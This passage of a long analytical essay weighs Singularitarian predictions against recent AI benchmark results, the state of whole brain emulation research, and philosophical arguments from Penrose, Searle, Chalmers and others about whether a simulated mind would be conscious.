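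Winfield's estimate may be reasonable for evolution, the method he chose, but training a model takes far less energy. A data centre that drew a gigawatt for a whole year would use about 0.03 exajoules, a three-millionth of his figure. Training needs less energy because the algorithm calculates which way to change each weight, while evolution has to try changes at random. The models also learn from text people have already written, so they don't have to repeat the evolution that produced the writers.

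Kurzweil's predictions have held up better. He was right that self-organising methods would matter and that a fairly simple design could produce complicated behaviour, though language models arrived without the detailed brain models he had planned to learn from.

Kurzweil's hardware threshold was also a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. A brain would need a little over thirty years to perform that many on Kurzweil's figure, and more than 600 years on Carlsmith's central estimate. By either estimate, training GPT-4 took at least as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood, yet GPT-4 still couldn't do many things that an adult can. Either brains perform more computation than these estimates allow, or they learn much more efficiently than GPT-4 did.

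### Test scores in late 2026

AI models have quickly gone from failing the hardest tests to doing well on them. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Humans can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This score is comparable with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

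When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), by the technology outlet QbitAI, reported that Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer measure progress. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the original set had 50 problems, some of them faulty, but corrections can't explain a rise that large.

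Anyone who said in 2011 that computers would never get this far without a theory of cognition was wrong. The scores still don't establish human-level intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that for Astra. Both tests pose self-contained problems with a clear standard of success, which makes them easier to practise for than a job where the worker has to decide what the problem is. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses also shows that a score depends on both the model and the software around it. Tests of finished answers also don't measure how much experience the system needed beforehand. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments.

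### Why LeCun and Marcus are unconvinced

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He accepts that machines could have minds and that they can learn from data, but he objects that text contains too little about the physical world. He has often pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain two million bytes per second, has taken in about 10^14 bytes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data, which is more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and use those predictions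 to plan.

High scores in mathematics don't refute his objection, because mathematics requires no experience of kitchens or traffic. A robot that learned to drive in about twenty hours of practice, as a teenager can, would be better evidence against it. His case against language models has weakened, though, because developers now train many of them on images and sound as well as text, and it is hard to draw a line between a language model and the kind of system he wants.

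*AGI has arrived* (September 2026), in the Spanish newspaper Expansión, reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. For years he has argued that neural networks generalise unreliably when a problem differs too much from their training, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary programming. ARC-AGI-3 is awkward for his argument because its designers made the games unfamiliar precisely to test this kind of generalisation. When models improve by writing and running programs, Marcus reasonably counts this as support for the combination he recommended. But if developers can add such tools as they go along, it is unclear why this should count as a failure of the current path.

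If LeCun or Marcus is right, Allen and Greaves may still be right to doubt the 2045 date, even though their main premise failed. Progress would again depend on an idea that nobody has had or made to work, and Kurzweil's curves cannot show when someone will.

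## Whether a brain can be copied into a computer

If machine intelligence still needs an idea that nobody has had, one alternative is to copy a working brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University, argued that this requires knowing what the parts of a brain are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours, but not why the whole arrangement produces thought. Similarly, programmers who write emulators for old games consoles reproduce what the console's chip does without needing to know the games.

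An emulation in this sense reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

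### From tissue to software

The work has six steps:

1. **Preserve the brain.** Chemicals fix the tissue so that it doesn't decay. (Kurzweil hoped that tiny robots would scan living brains from inside, but detailed mapping still requires dead tissue.)
2. **Image it.** A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair.
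3. **Trace the connections.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
4. **Infer what each cell and synapse does.** A photograph can show that two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other. Researchers have to estimate this from the shape of the synapse, from chemical labels, or from recordings they made while the animal was alive.
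5. **Run the model.** It needs a simulated or robotic body, so that it has something to sense and something to move.
6. **Check it.** The model should predict brain activity that its builders held back, and behave as the animal would.

The second and third steps have become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have since made correction about as cheap as imaging. If so, mapping a mouse brain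 would cost around half a billion dollars.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, not even in a worm. The same report expects recordings from mammals to remain partial for the foreseeable future, because of physical limits on seeing into a large living brain. Researchers will therefore have to learn, in small animals, how to work out what a neuron does from what it looks like.

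### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain, from a diagram of mental functions down to quantum physics. For most levels, they estimated how much storage and computing a simulation of a human brain would need, and when $1 million would buy enough computing. They gave two dates for each of these levels, one based on the fast trend in supercomputer prices and one based on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

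| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Date, fast trend | Date, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| The firing of each neuron | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
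| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

These figures are rough, and the inputs for the second row multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The fast trend has already failed. El Capitan passed 10^18 operations per second, but it cost about $600 million and arrived five years after the date in the table. The slow trend, which makes computing ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, looks better. At that rate, 10^18 operations per second would cost $1 million in about 2041.

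In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most of the experts chose one of three levels of detail for an emulation, ranging from the firing of each neuron to the concentrations of small molecules. The most detailed of these levels needs ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed. Two participants thought that an emulation might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes, at least at first.

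Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", which means that events below a certain size affect larger ones only in ways that a simple rule can summarise. Physicists can predict a laser's beam without following each atom because lasers have this property. Turbulent water lacks it, since small eddies change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation.

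The physicist Richard Jones doubts that the brain has a convenient level below which a copy could ignore the details. In *Your Mind Will Not Be Uploaded* (2014), he pointed out that engineers design chips to have such a cut-off. A voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, and slight variations in the transistor don't change the result. Nobody designed the brain to have one. Jones thinks the basic unit of computing in living things is the molecule. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has no neurons but finds food using chemical reactions inside its single cell. Synapses also store learned information partly in the state of their molecules, which a wiring diagram leaves out.

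An emulation may not need to track each molecule. Random fluctuations in a group of 10,000 molecules are typically about 1 per cent, so a model can often replace the group with an average. In a group of 25 they are about 20 per cent, and an average is much less reliable. But real brains have to work despite this noise, and a copy with errors smaller than the noise would be hard to tell from the original. Jones's argument is stronger against scanning a brain than against simulating one. Even if a model needs only the number of each kind of molecule at each synapse, somebody has to measure those numbers, and electron microscopes show very little of this information. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see fine detail, preserves some molecular labels, but nobody has yet used it to map a whole brain with all the labels a model might need.

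### A million lines of code

In August 2010, the year before he used the size of the genome against Allen and Greaves, Kurzweil turned it into an estimate of how much code a simulated brain would need:

- 3 billion letters at 2 bits each make 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes (Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million)
- removing the repetition leaves about 50 million bytes
- about half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes
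- at 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code

The biologist PZ Myers replied within days in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, where he argued that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. He compared the genome to data, and said that the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein that helps to control cell growth. Its 184 amino acids take up 138 bytes of the genome, which Myers thought Kurzweil would compress to about 12. Nobody could work out from those bytes what the protein does, so biologists had to discover by experiment that it acts on a chain of other proteins.

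Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, and that he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He had used the genome only as evidence of how complex the brain's design could be. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that Kurzweil and Myers then agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it. They still disagreed about the limit on its complexity. Myers's *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple too.

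Kurzweil's mistake is to leave out whatever reads the genome. A computer can print a billion digits of pi from a very short program, but only because the computer already does arithmetic. The correct limit is

shortest program that grows a brain ≤ genome + program that imitates a cell reading the genome

and Kurzweil counted only the first term on the right. The second might not be very long, since the laws of chemistry are compact, but a program that worked everything out from those laws would take far too long to run. A faster one would need a great many facts about particular proteins. In 2010 Myers gave the folding of proteins as an example of a basic problem that was still unsolved. Since then AI programs such as AlphaFold have learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences. That removes one of his examples, but a shape isn't a full account of what a protein does,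 so his prediction that no computer would derive one from the sequence by 2020 was correct.

Myers, too, overstated his case when he wrote that interactions during development keep adding information. In the sense that matters to Kurzweil's argument, new information can come only from outside, through chance or experience, because a fixed process that starts from the same point always ends at the same point. The processor comparison is weak here because an operating system is like what a brain learns after birth, which Kurzweil had never claimed people inherit.

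Kurzweil's point that the inherited design relies on repeated patterns therefore still stands. It is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a mind that learns, but it doesn't help anyone copy a mind that has already learned, because the genome leaves out most of the details that distinguish one adult from another. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of every neuron's firing would take 8,000 terabytes, which is 320 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The length of a program also doesn't show how long it will take to write. There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, and hardly any of them would do anything like a brain.

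### The chip that copied well and the worm that didn't

People have carried out most of the six steps on a computer chip. Around 2010 a group of enthusiasts called Visual6502 photographed a 1970s processor, the MOS 6502, under a microscope, traced its wires and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. The simulation could run the original Atari games.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then used the simulation to test the methods of neuroscience, and published the results as *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled the transistors one at a time, as if studying brain injuries, and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that some games rely on more than others, but a researcher could easily mistake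 one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen, and looked for common patterns in activity across all the transistors. These methods detected the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They did not reveal the basic organisation that any textbook on the chip explains, with separate parts for storing numbers, doing arithmetic and decoding instructions.

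This result counts against Kurzweil's original plan, which was to understand each region of the brain and then rebuild it. If the methods fail on 3,510 transistors whose every state is visible, more data of the same kind may not explain a brain, although a brain is not a processor and the methods may suit it better. The result is somewhat encouraging for copying, because the enthusiasts had a working copy of the chip before anyone analysed it this way. But they already knew what a transistor does, and neuroscientists don't have equivalent knowledge of the brain's components.

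A wiring diagram has so far not been enough to fully emulate *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published the diagram in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing nerve fibres by hand. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an emulation of an invertebrate. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still could not point to a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

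The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong most of the connections are, or how each neuron turns its inputs into an output. Many neurons send graded signals instead of firing, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. The worm also has over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells with no direct connection to their source. When Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often went where researchers would not have predicted from the wiring diagram. Researchers also pieced together the original diagram from several animals, and two worms of the same age may differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

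OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in the version the report describes, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, signals pass both ways. It models 136 of the neurons in detail and moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the zigzag shows what modelling can achieve with plenty of data, not that behaviour can be predicted from the wiring alone.

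A third team, Simeon and colleagues, ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If more data kept helping at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is a large but not absurd number for two minutes of prediction, and the networks would still not simulate the worm's body or behaviour.

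### Flies, fish and a grain of mouse brain

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring diagram has been more useful. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. People spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing.

Philip Shiu and colleagues built a very simple model from it. Each of about 127,000 neurons adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and each synapse excites or inhibits according to the transmitter that the neuron probably uses. The only free parameter was the strength shared by every synapse. The team set it so that a strong taste of sugar would drive one feeding neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, mostly about which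 neurons respond during feeding and grooming and which are necessary. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 cases.

This is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict function, and it counts against the strongest version of Jones's objection, since the model contains no molecular detail at all. The test was a favourable one, though. It concerned fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle, which biologists had already studied closely. The model is silent until somebody stimulates it, it never learns, and it has no hunger or sleep. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 report, which describes the result warmly.)

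Other teams have made virtual flies that walk and fly convincingly. Vaxenburg and colleagues gave theirs 67 body segments and trained an artificial neural network to control them. The network isn't a copy of a fly's brain, so its success shows that a model can move like a fly but work quite differently from one. The last of the six steps therefore can't rely on behaviour alone.

The largest volume of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare a cell's structure with its activity. A similar block of human cortex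 is less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to this work. Computing power is not holding it back. The report estimates that a simple model of every neuron in a mouse would need 1–2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest AI chips could hold between them. Teams have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and no measured human wiring.

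### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram tried to get round that shortage. His Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, measured samples of neurons, worked out statistical rules for how different types connect, and used them to generate a circuit. In July 2009 he told the TED conference in Oxford that his approach could produce a human brain within ten years.

Blue Brain's best-known result, published in 2015, was a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. By then the European Union had made Markram's goal part of the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and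 Markram lost control of it the following year. When it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities, but no simulated human brain that could do what a person does. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

Markram's forecast was far off, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts from people raising money for the work they describe. Its failure is weaker evidence about whether a brain can be copied. The 2015 circuit was a plausible piece of generic rat cortex rather than a copy of a particular rat's, so it could not have contained anything a rat had learned. Slicing and scanning a whole brain is a different method, and nobody has yet tried it on a mammal.

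### Energy

Winfield raises a separate objection, that simulated brains use too much energy. He estimates that simulating the worm's nervous system takes about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times the 0.004 joules an hour that the animal uses. From this he conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses.

His figure for the animal is too high because it applies to an organism that weighs a milligram, and a worm weighs only a few thousandths of that. If energy use rises with the three-quarter power of weight, as it roughly does among animals, the simulation uses over 100,000 times as much energy as the worm. His figure for the simulation, 9 joules, is for a small robot controlled by an artificial network of about the worm's size, which is much simpler than the worm's chemistry.

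Even so, the comparison doesn't rule out a human emulation. Winfield thinks that a network as complex as a human brain would use 10^10 to 10^12 times as much power as the worm's, or between 25 megawatts and 2.5 gigawatts. A real brain uses about 20 watts, so the emulation would be far less efficient, but the lower figure is about what a large supercomputer uses now.

His estimate that evolving a human-equivalent AI would take nearly 200 years of the world's energy also depends on hardware. At those power levels, the energy he allowed for testing one candidate would be enough for between one and 127 years of simulated life. The top machine on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, did about 4.4 billion operations per joule in 2014, when he first published on the subject, and about 73 billion in late 2024. That improvement alone cuts 200 years to about 12, and an emulation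 doesn't need to repeat evolution.

The conjecture is false as a general rule. A computer that forecasts a hurricane uses far less energy than the hurricane, because the forecast leaves out nearly everything about the individual drops of water. Winfield also mentions the 2016 match in which the Go champion Lee Sedol burned about 170 Calories in two hours and the program AlphaGo used some 50,000 times more energy. Within a few years, free programs that could beat any professional ran on a good home computer, which draws perhaps five times as much power as Lee did.

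The energy needed depends mostly on how much a model can leave out. At 73 billion operations per joule, Sandberg and Bostrom's model of each neuron's firing would need about 14 megawatts. Adding the voltages and currents inside the cells raises this to 140 gigawatts, the output of more than a hundred large power stations. Adding the concentrations of small molecules brings it to 140 terawatts, about eight times the world's entire energy use in 2010. If Jones is right about the molecules, Winfield has a serious point until hardware becomes thousands of times more efficient, but he doesn't if the simple fly model is a good guide.

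### Results to look for

The worm is still the obvious place to start. A convincing emulation would be built from a single worm's wiring and chemistry, without being adjusted to match its behaviour, and would predict what the worm does when researchers switch off neurons whose effects the modellers have never seen. Reproducing the zigzag with all 302 neurons would be much weaker evidence.

Data from a young zebrafish could test the fourth step. In a dataset called ZAPBench, researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons, most of the fish's brain, for about two hours. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring diagram of the same fish to follow about a year after their report. If models that include the wiring predict the recordings much better than models trained on past activity alone, structure does reveal function. Little or no improvement would be harder to interpret, because the recordings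 captured only about one picture a second.

Copying an individual is harder than copying a species, and flies could test it too. Researchers could train some flies to avoid an odour, leave others untrained, and give scans of their brains to modellers who don't know which is which. If the models of the trained flies avoid the odour, then memories survive preservation and show up in the scan. If every model behaves like an untrained fly, even though the wiring is accurate, Jones will have strong evidence that the missing part is molecular. (Whether such a copy would be conscious, or the same individual, is a separate question.)

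Sandberg and Bostrom proposed simulating the same small brain at several levels of detail. If the behaviour stops changing once the model includes, say, the voltages inside each cell, finer detail can be left out and the table of computing requirements can serve as a forecast. If every extra layer of chemistry changes the behaviour again, emulation will be hard to achieve, however cheap scanning becomes.

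According to the 2025 summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. On that timetable, a fly or a fish should pass tests like these by about 2035. A goal of uploading a person by 2045 would then leave ten years to get from a fly to a brain with 600,000 times as many neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

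## Whether a simulated mind would be a mind

Even a brain emulation that passed every test of behaviour would leave two questions open: whether it experienced anything, and whether it was the person whose brain went into the scanner. Some critics doubt that a computer could get as far as the behaviour. People often run these objections together, but they threaten different parts of the Singularitarian argument:

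| Objection | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|
| A computer can't even behave as a mind does | No runaway progress and no uploading, at least with computers |
| A computer could behave like a mind but understand and experience nothing | Runaway progress is still possible, but an uploaded person feels nothing |
| A conscious copy of a person would be somebody else | Conscious machines are possible, but the original person doesn't survive |

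Runaway progress, as in Good's argument, requires only that machines behave capably. Winfield, who doubts most of Kurzweil's other claims, concedes that a robot as smart as a human wouldn't have to be conscious. Kurzweil needs more than capable behaviour, because he also promises that people will live on as software.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. A program that proves theorems is a system of this kind. Simplified, the argument runs:

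1. Suppose that a program, F, can prove every truth of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is equivalent to "F never proves G".
3. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it never proves G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and therefore knows that G is true.
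5. She has established something that F can't prove, which contradicts step 1.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum effects inside neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such effects would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a warm brain, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's colleague Stuart Hameroff disputed the calculation.

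The standard reply is that step 4 is too strong. The mathematician has shown only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be the program behind all her own mathematical beliefs, so she would have to know that those beliefs are consistent. Mathematicians have been wrong about this before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in axioms on which Gottlob Frege had built his life's work.

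The philosopher David Chalmers also rejects arguments from Gödel. His *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) responds to Selmer Bringsjord, who also thinks that human minds exceed computers, and adds two answers that even someone convinced by Penrose could use. If people are computers of a sort, then computation can produce the whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the limit of what it can produce. If people are not computers, their brains must use some natural process that goes beyond computation, and engineers could build that process into a machine. Penrose's argument therefore counts against minds in digital computers, but not against artificial minds in general.

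Recent successes in mathematics, such as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest problems, make the limit Penrose describes look less important, since a machine that can't prove one peculiar statement about itself may still be able to design its successor. These successes don't strictly refute Penrose, because his argument doesn't identify any ordinary problem that a computer can't solve.

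### Complex systems and convincing conversation

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith base their objection on a different kind of mathematics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the brain and body.
2. To build a machine that does what this system does, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system well enough.
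3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system. Its parts and their interactions change over time, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and no sample of its past is representative of its future.
4. So nobody will build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Conversation is one of their main examples, because each remark changes the context for the next and speakers keep saying things nobody has said before.

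Step 2 is the weak point, because predicting what a particular system will do is much harder than producing behaviour of the same kind. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris three months from now, but a climate model can produce realistic storms throughout a simulated century. Chalmers gave a similar answer to another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, who had argued that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers argued that an emulation with errors no larger than the brain's own noise would behave in ways the person could have behaved, though not always exactly as they would have.

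Language models avoid the problem because building one doesn't require modelling a brain. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of character, but only 36 per cent of the time without those instructions, which means much of its success came from playing the character.

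Landgrebe and Smith can reply that five minutes is too short to count as mastery of conversation. That is reasonable, and their point about unrepresentative samples describes well how trained systems fail when circumstances change. But they claimed a mathematical impossibility, and if machines can manage five minutes, and later models manage an hour or a working week, it is hard to say where the impossibility begins.

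### Searle's two rooms

In April 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books under the title "I Married a Computer". He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but argued that none of it had any bearing on whether they would be conscious.

His best-known argument, the Chinese room, dates from 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a version in which an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rule book and passes out the symbols it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, since the man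 has done everything a computer does when it runs one.

In the review, Searle added a "Chess Room" to address Deep Blue. A man who has never heard of chess follows a rule book for shuffling symbols and, without knowing it, wins games. Searle thought that Deep Blue knew no more about chess than this man does. The argument also applies to neural networks, he wrote, because an ordinary symbol-shuffling computer can carry out any computation they can. The same is true of today's language models, so the man could in principle run one by hand.

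Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication. He argued that even a perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of the brain to produce consciousness. He did not think consciousness required living tissue, and he saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain with a different chemistry. But its builders would have to reproduce whatever in the brain causes consciousness, as the makers of an artificial heart reproduce the heart's pumping.

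### Kurzweil's reply

In May The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil with Searle's reply. Kurzweil argued that the man in the room is only a small part of the system, like the processor in a computer. He attributed the understanding to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also said that he meant "functionally equivalent re-creation" rather than mere simulation, and that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza.

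Searle replied that if the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, the whole system has no way either. In 1980 he had defended this step by supposing that the man memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head, so that he is the whole system but still understands no Chinese. Searle also thought "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, because a pocket calculator can give the same answers as a person without the conscious thoughts a person has while working them out.

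Kurzweil is right that Searle's thought experiment doesn't prove its conclusion. If somebody asks the man who memorised the book for his favourite food, he might say hamburgers in English but write the Chinese symbols for dumplings. Arguably, he has two sets of beliefs in his head and access to only one of them. But this doesn't establish that the Chinese speaker exists. Kurzweil also claims that a competent questioner would soon expose anything that didn't really understand. That assumes behaviour is enough to settle whether something understands, which Searle denies.

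Kurzweil's longer reply appeared in the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). According to an extract in Angelica's (2001) message *Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*, he argued that Searle's reasoning would also imply that the human brain doesn't understand anything. He rewrote Searle's passage about meaningless symbols so that it described the brain's chemical signals, which are just as meaningless on their own. This is his best argument, because Searle must then say what neurons have that chips lack.

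Searle argued that brains must have whatever it takes to cause consciousness, since people know from their own case that brains cause it, but he admitted that nobody knows how. This supports his conclusion that running a program isn't enough *to guarantee* a mind, but not his stronger claim that a conscious computer is "out of the question".

The stomach comparison doesn't settle the issue either, because a simulated calculator gives real answers even though a simulated storm gets no one wet. Understanding a contract may be more like doing sums than like getting wet, while the reverse may be true of feeling pain. Searle would object that a machine does sums only because people interpret its voltages as numbers. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out that the parts of a running computer affect one another in patterns that can match those among neurons.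 This is true however anyone interprets the machine, but whether those patterns are enough for experience remains an open question.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers thinks a simulated mind would be a mind, and his main argument is a thought experiment from a 1995 paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until her whole brain is silicon. Her behaviour never changes, because each chip sends its neighbours the same signals they would have received from the original neuron.

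Chalmers imagines replacing a woman's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. If she has no experience at the end, it either vanished all at once or faded. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, then at some stage a red bus looked pale pink to her while she sincerely insisted that it was as bright as ever. She would have been awake, rational and completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he concludes her experience never changed.

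Searle described a third possibility in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The patient notices that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice announce that he can see a red object. It isn't clear how he could notice this, because if every chip does its neuron's work, no part of the brain is left over to have the thoughts he can't voice.

Kurzweil used a simpler version of the replacement argument in his book, starting from implants that already help deaf people to hear. In his review, Searle replied that Kurzweil had changed the subject. He argued that an implant works because it has real effects on nerves, so anyone who relies on implants has given up the claim that only the software matters. This is a fair point about uploading. The replacement argument shows at most that a brain made of chips would be conscious. A defender of uploading must still show that one computer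 running a model of all those chips would be conscious too.

The argument also depends on the chips being possible. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, thinks experience may depend on the electrical oscillations that occur in neurons as charged particles move across cell membranes. He doubts that anyone could replace neurons with something different and leave behaviour unchanged. Chalmers answers that the match doesn't have to be perfect. Two neurons that normally fire together could fire a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) apart without affecting the argument, because the brain's own timing is much less precise than that. The patient only has to keep behaving normally and not report that the world is fading.

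Chalmers suspects that such replacement is possible and may happen within decades. It would show whether Godfrey-Smith is right about behaviour, but it could not convince Searle, who already expects a perfectly simulated brain to say that it feels fine.

### Whether consciousness needs life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the fullest recent version of the biological view. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that the brain's software can't be separated from its hardware the way a computer's can, because what a neuron does is closely connected to how it keeps itself alive. He has pointed out that some neurons seem to fire partly to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a true replacement for such a neuron might also need a metabolism.

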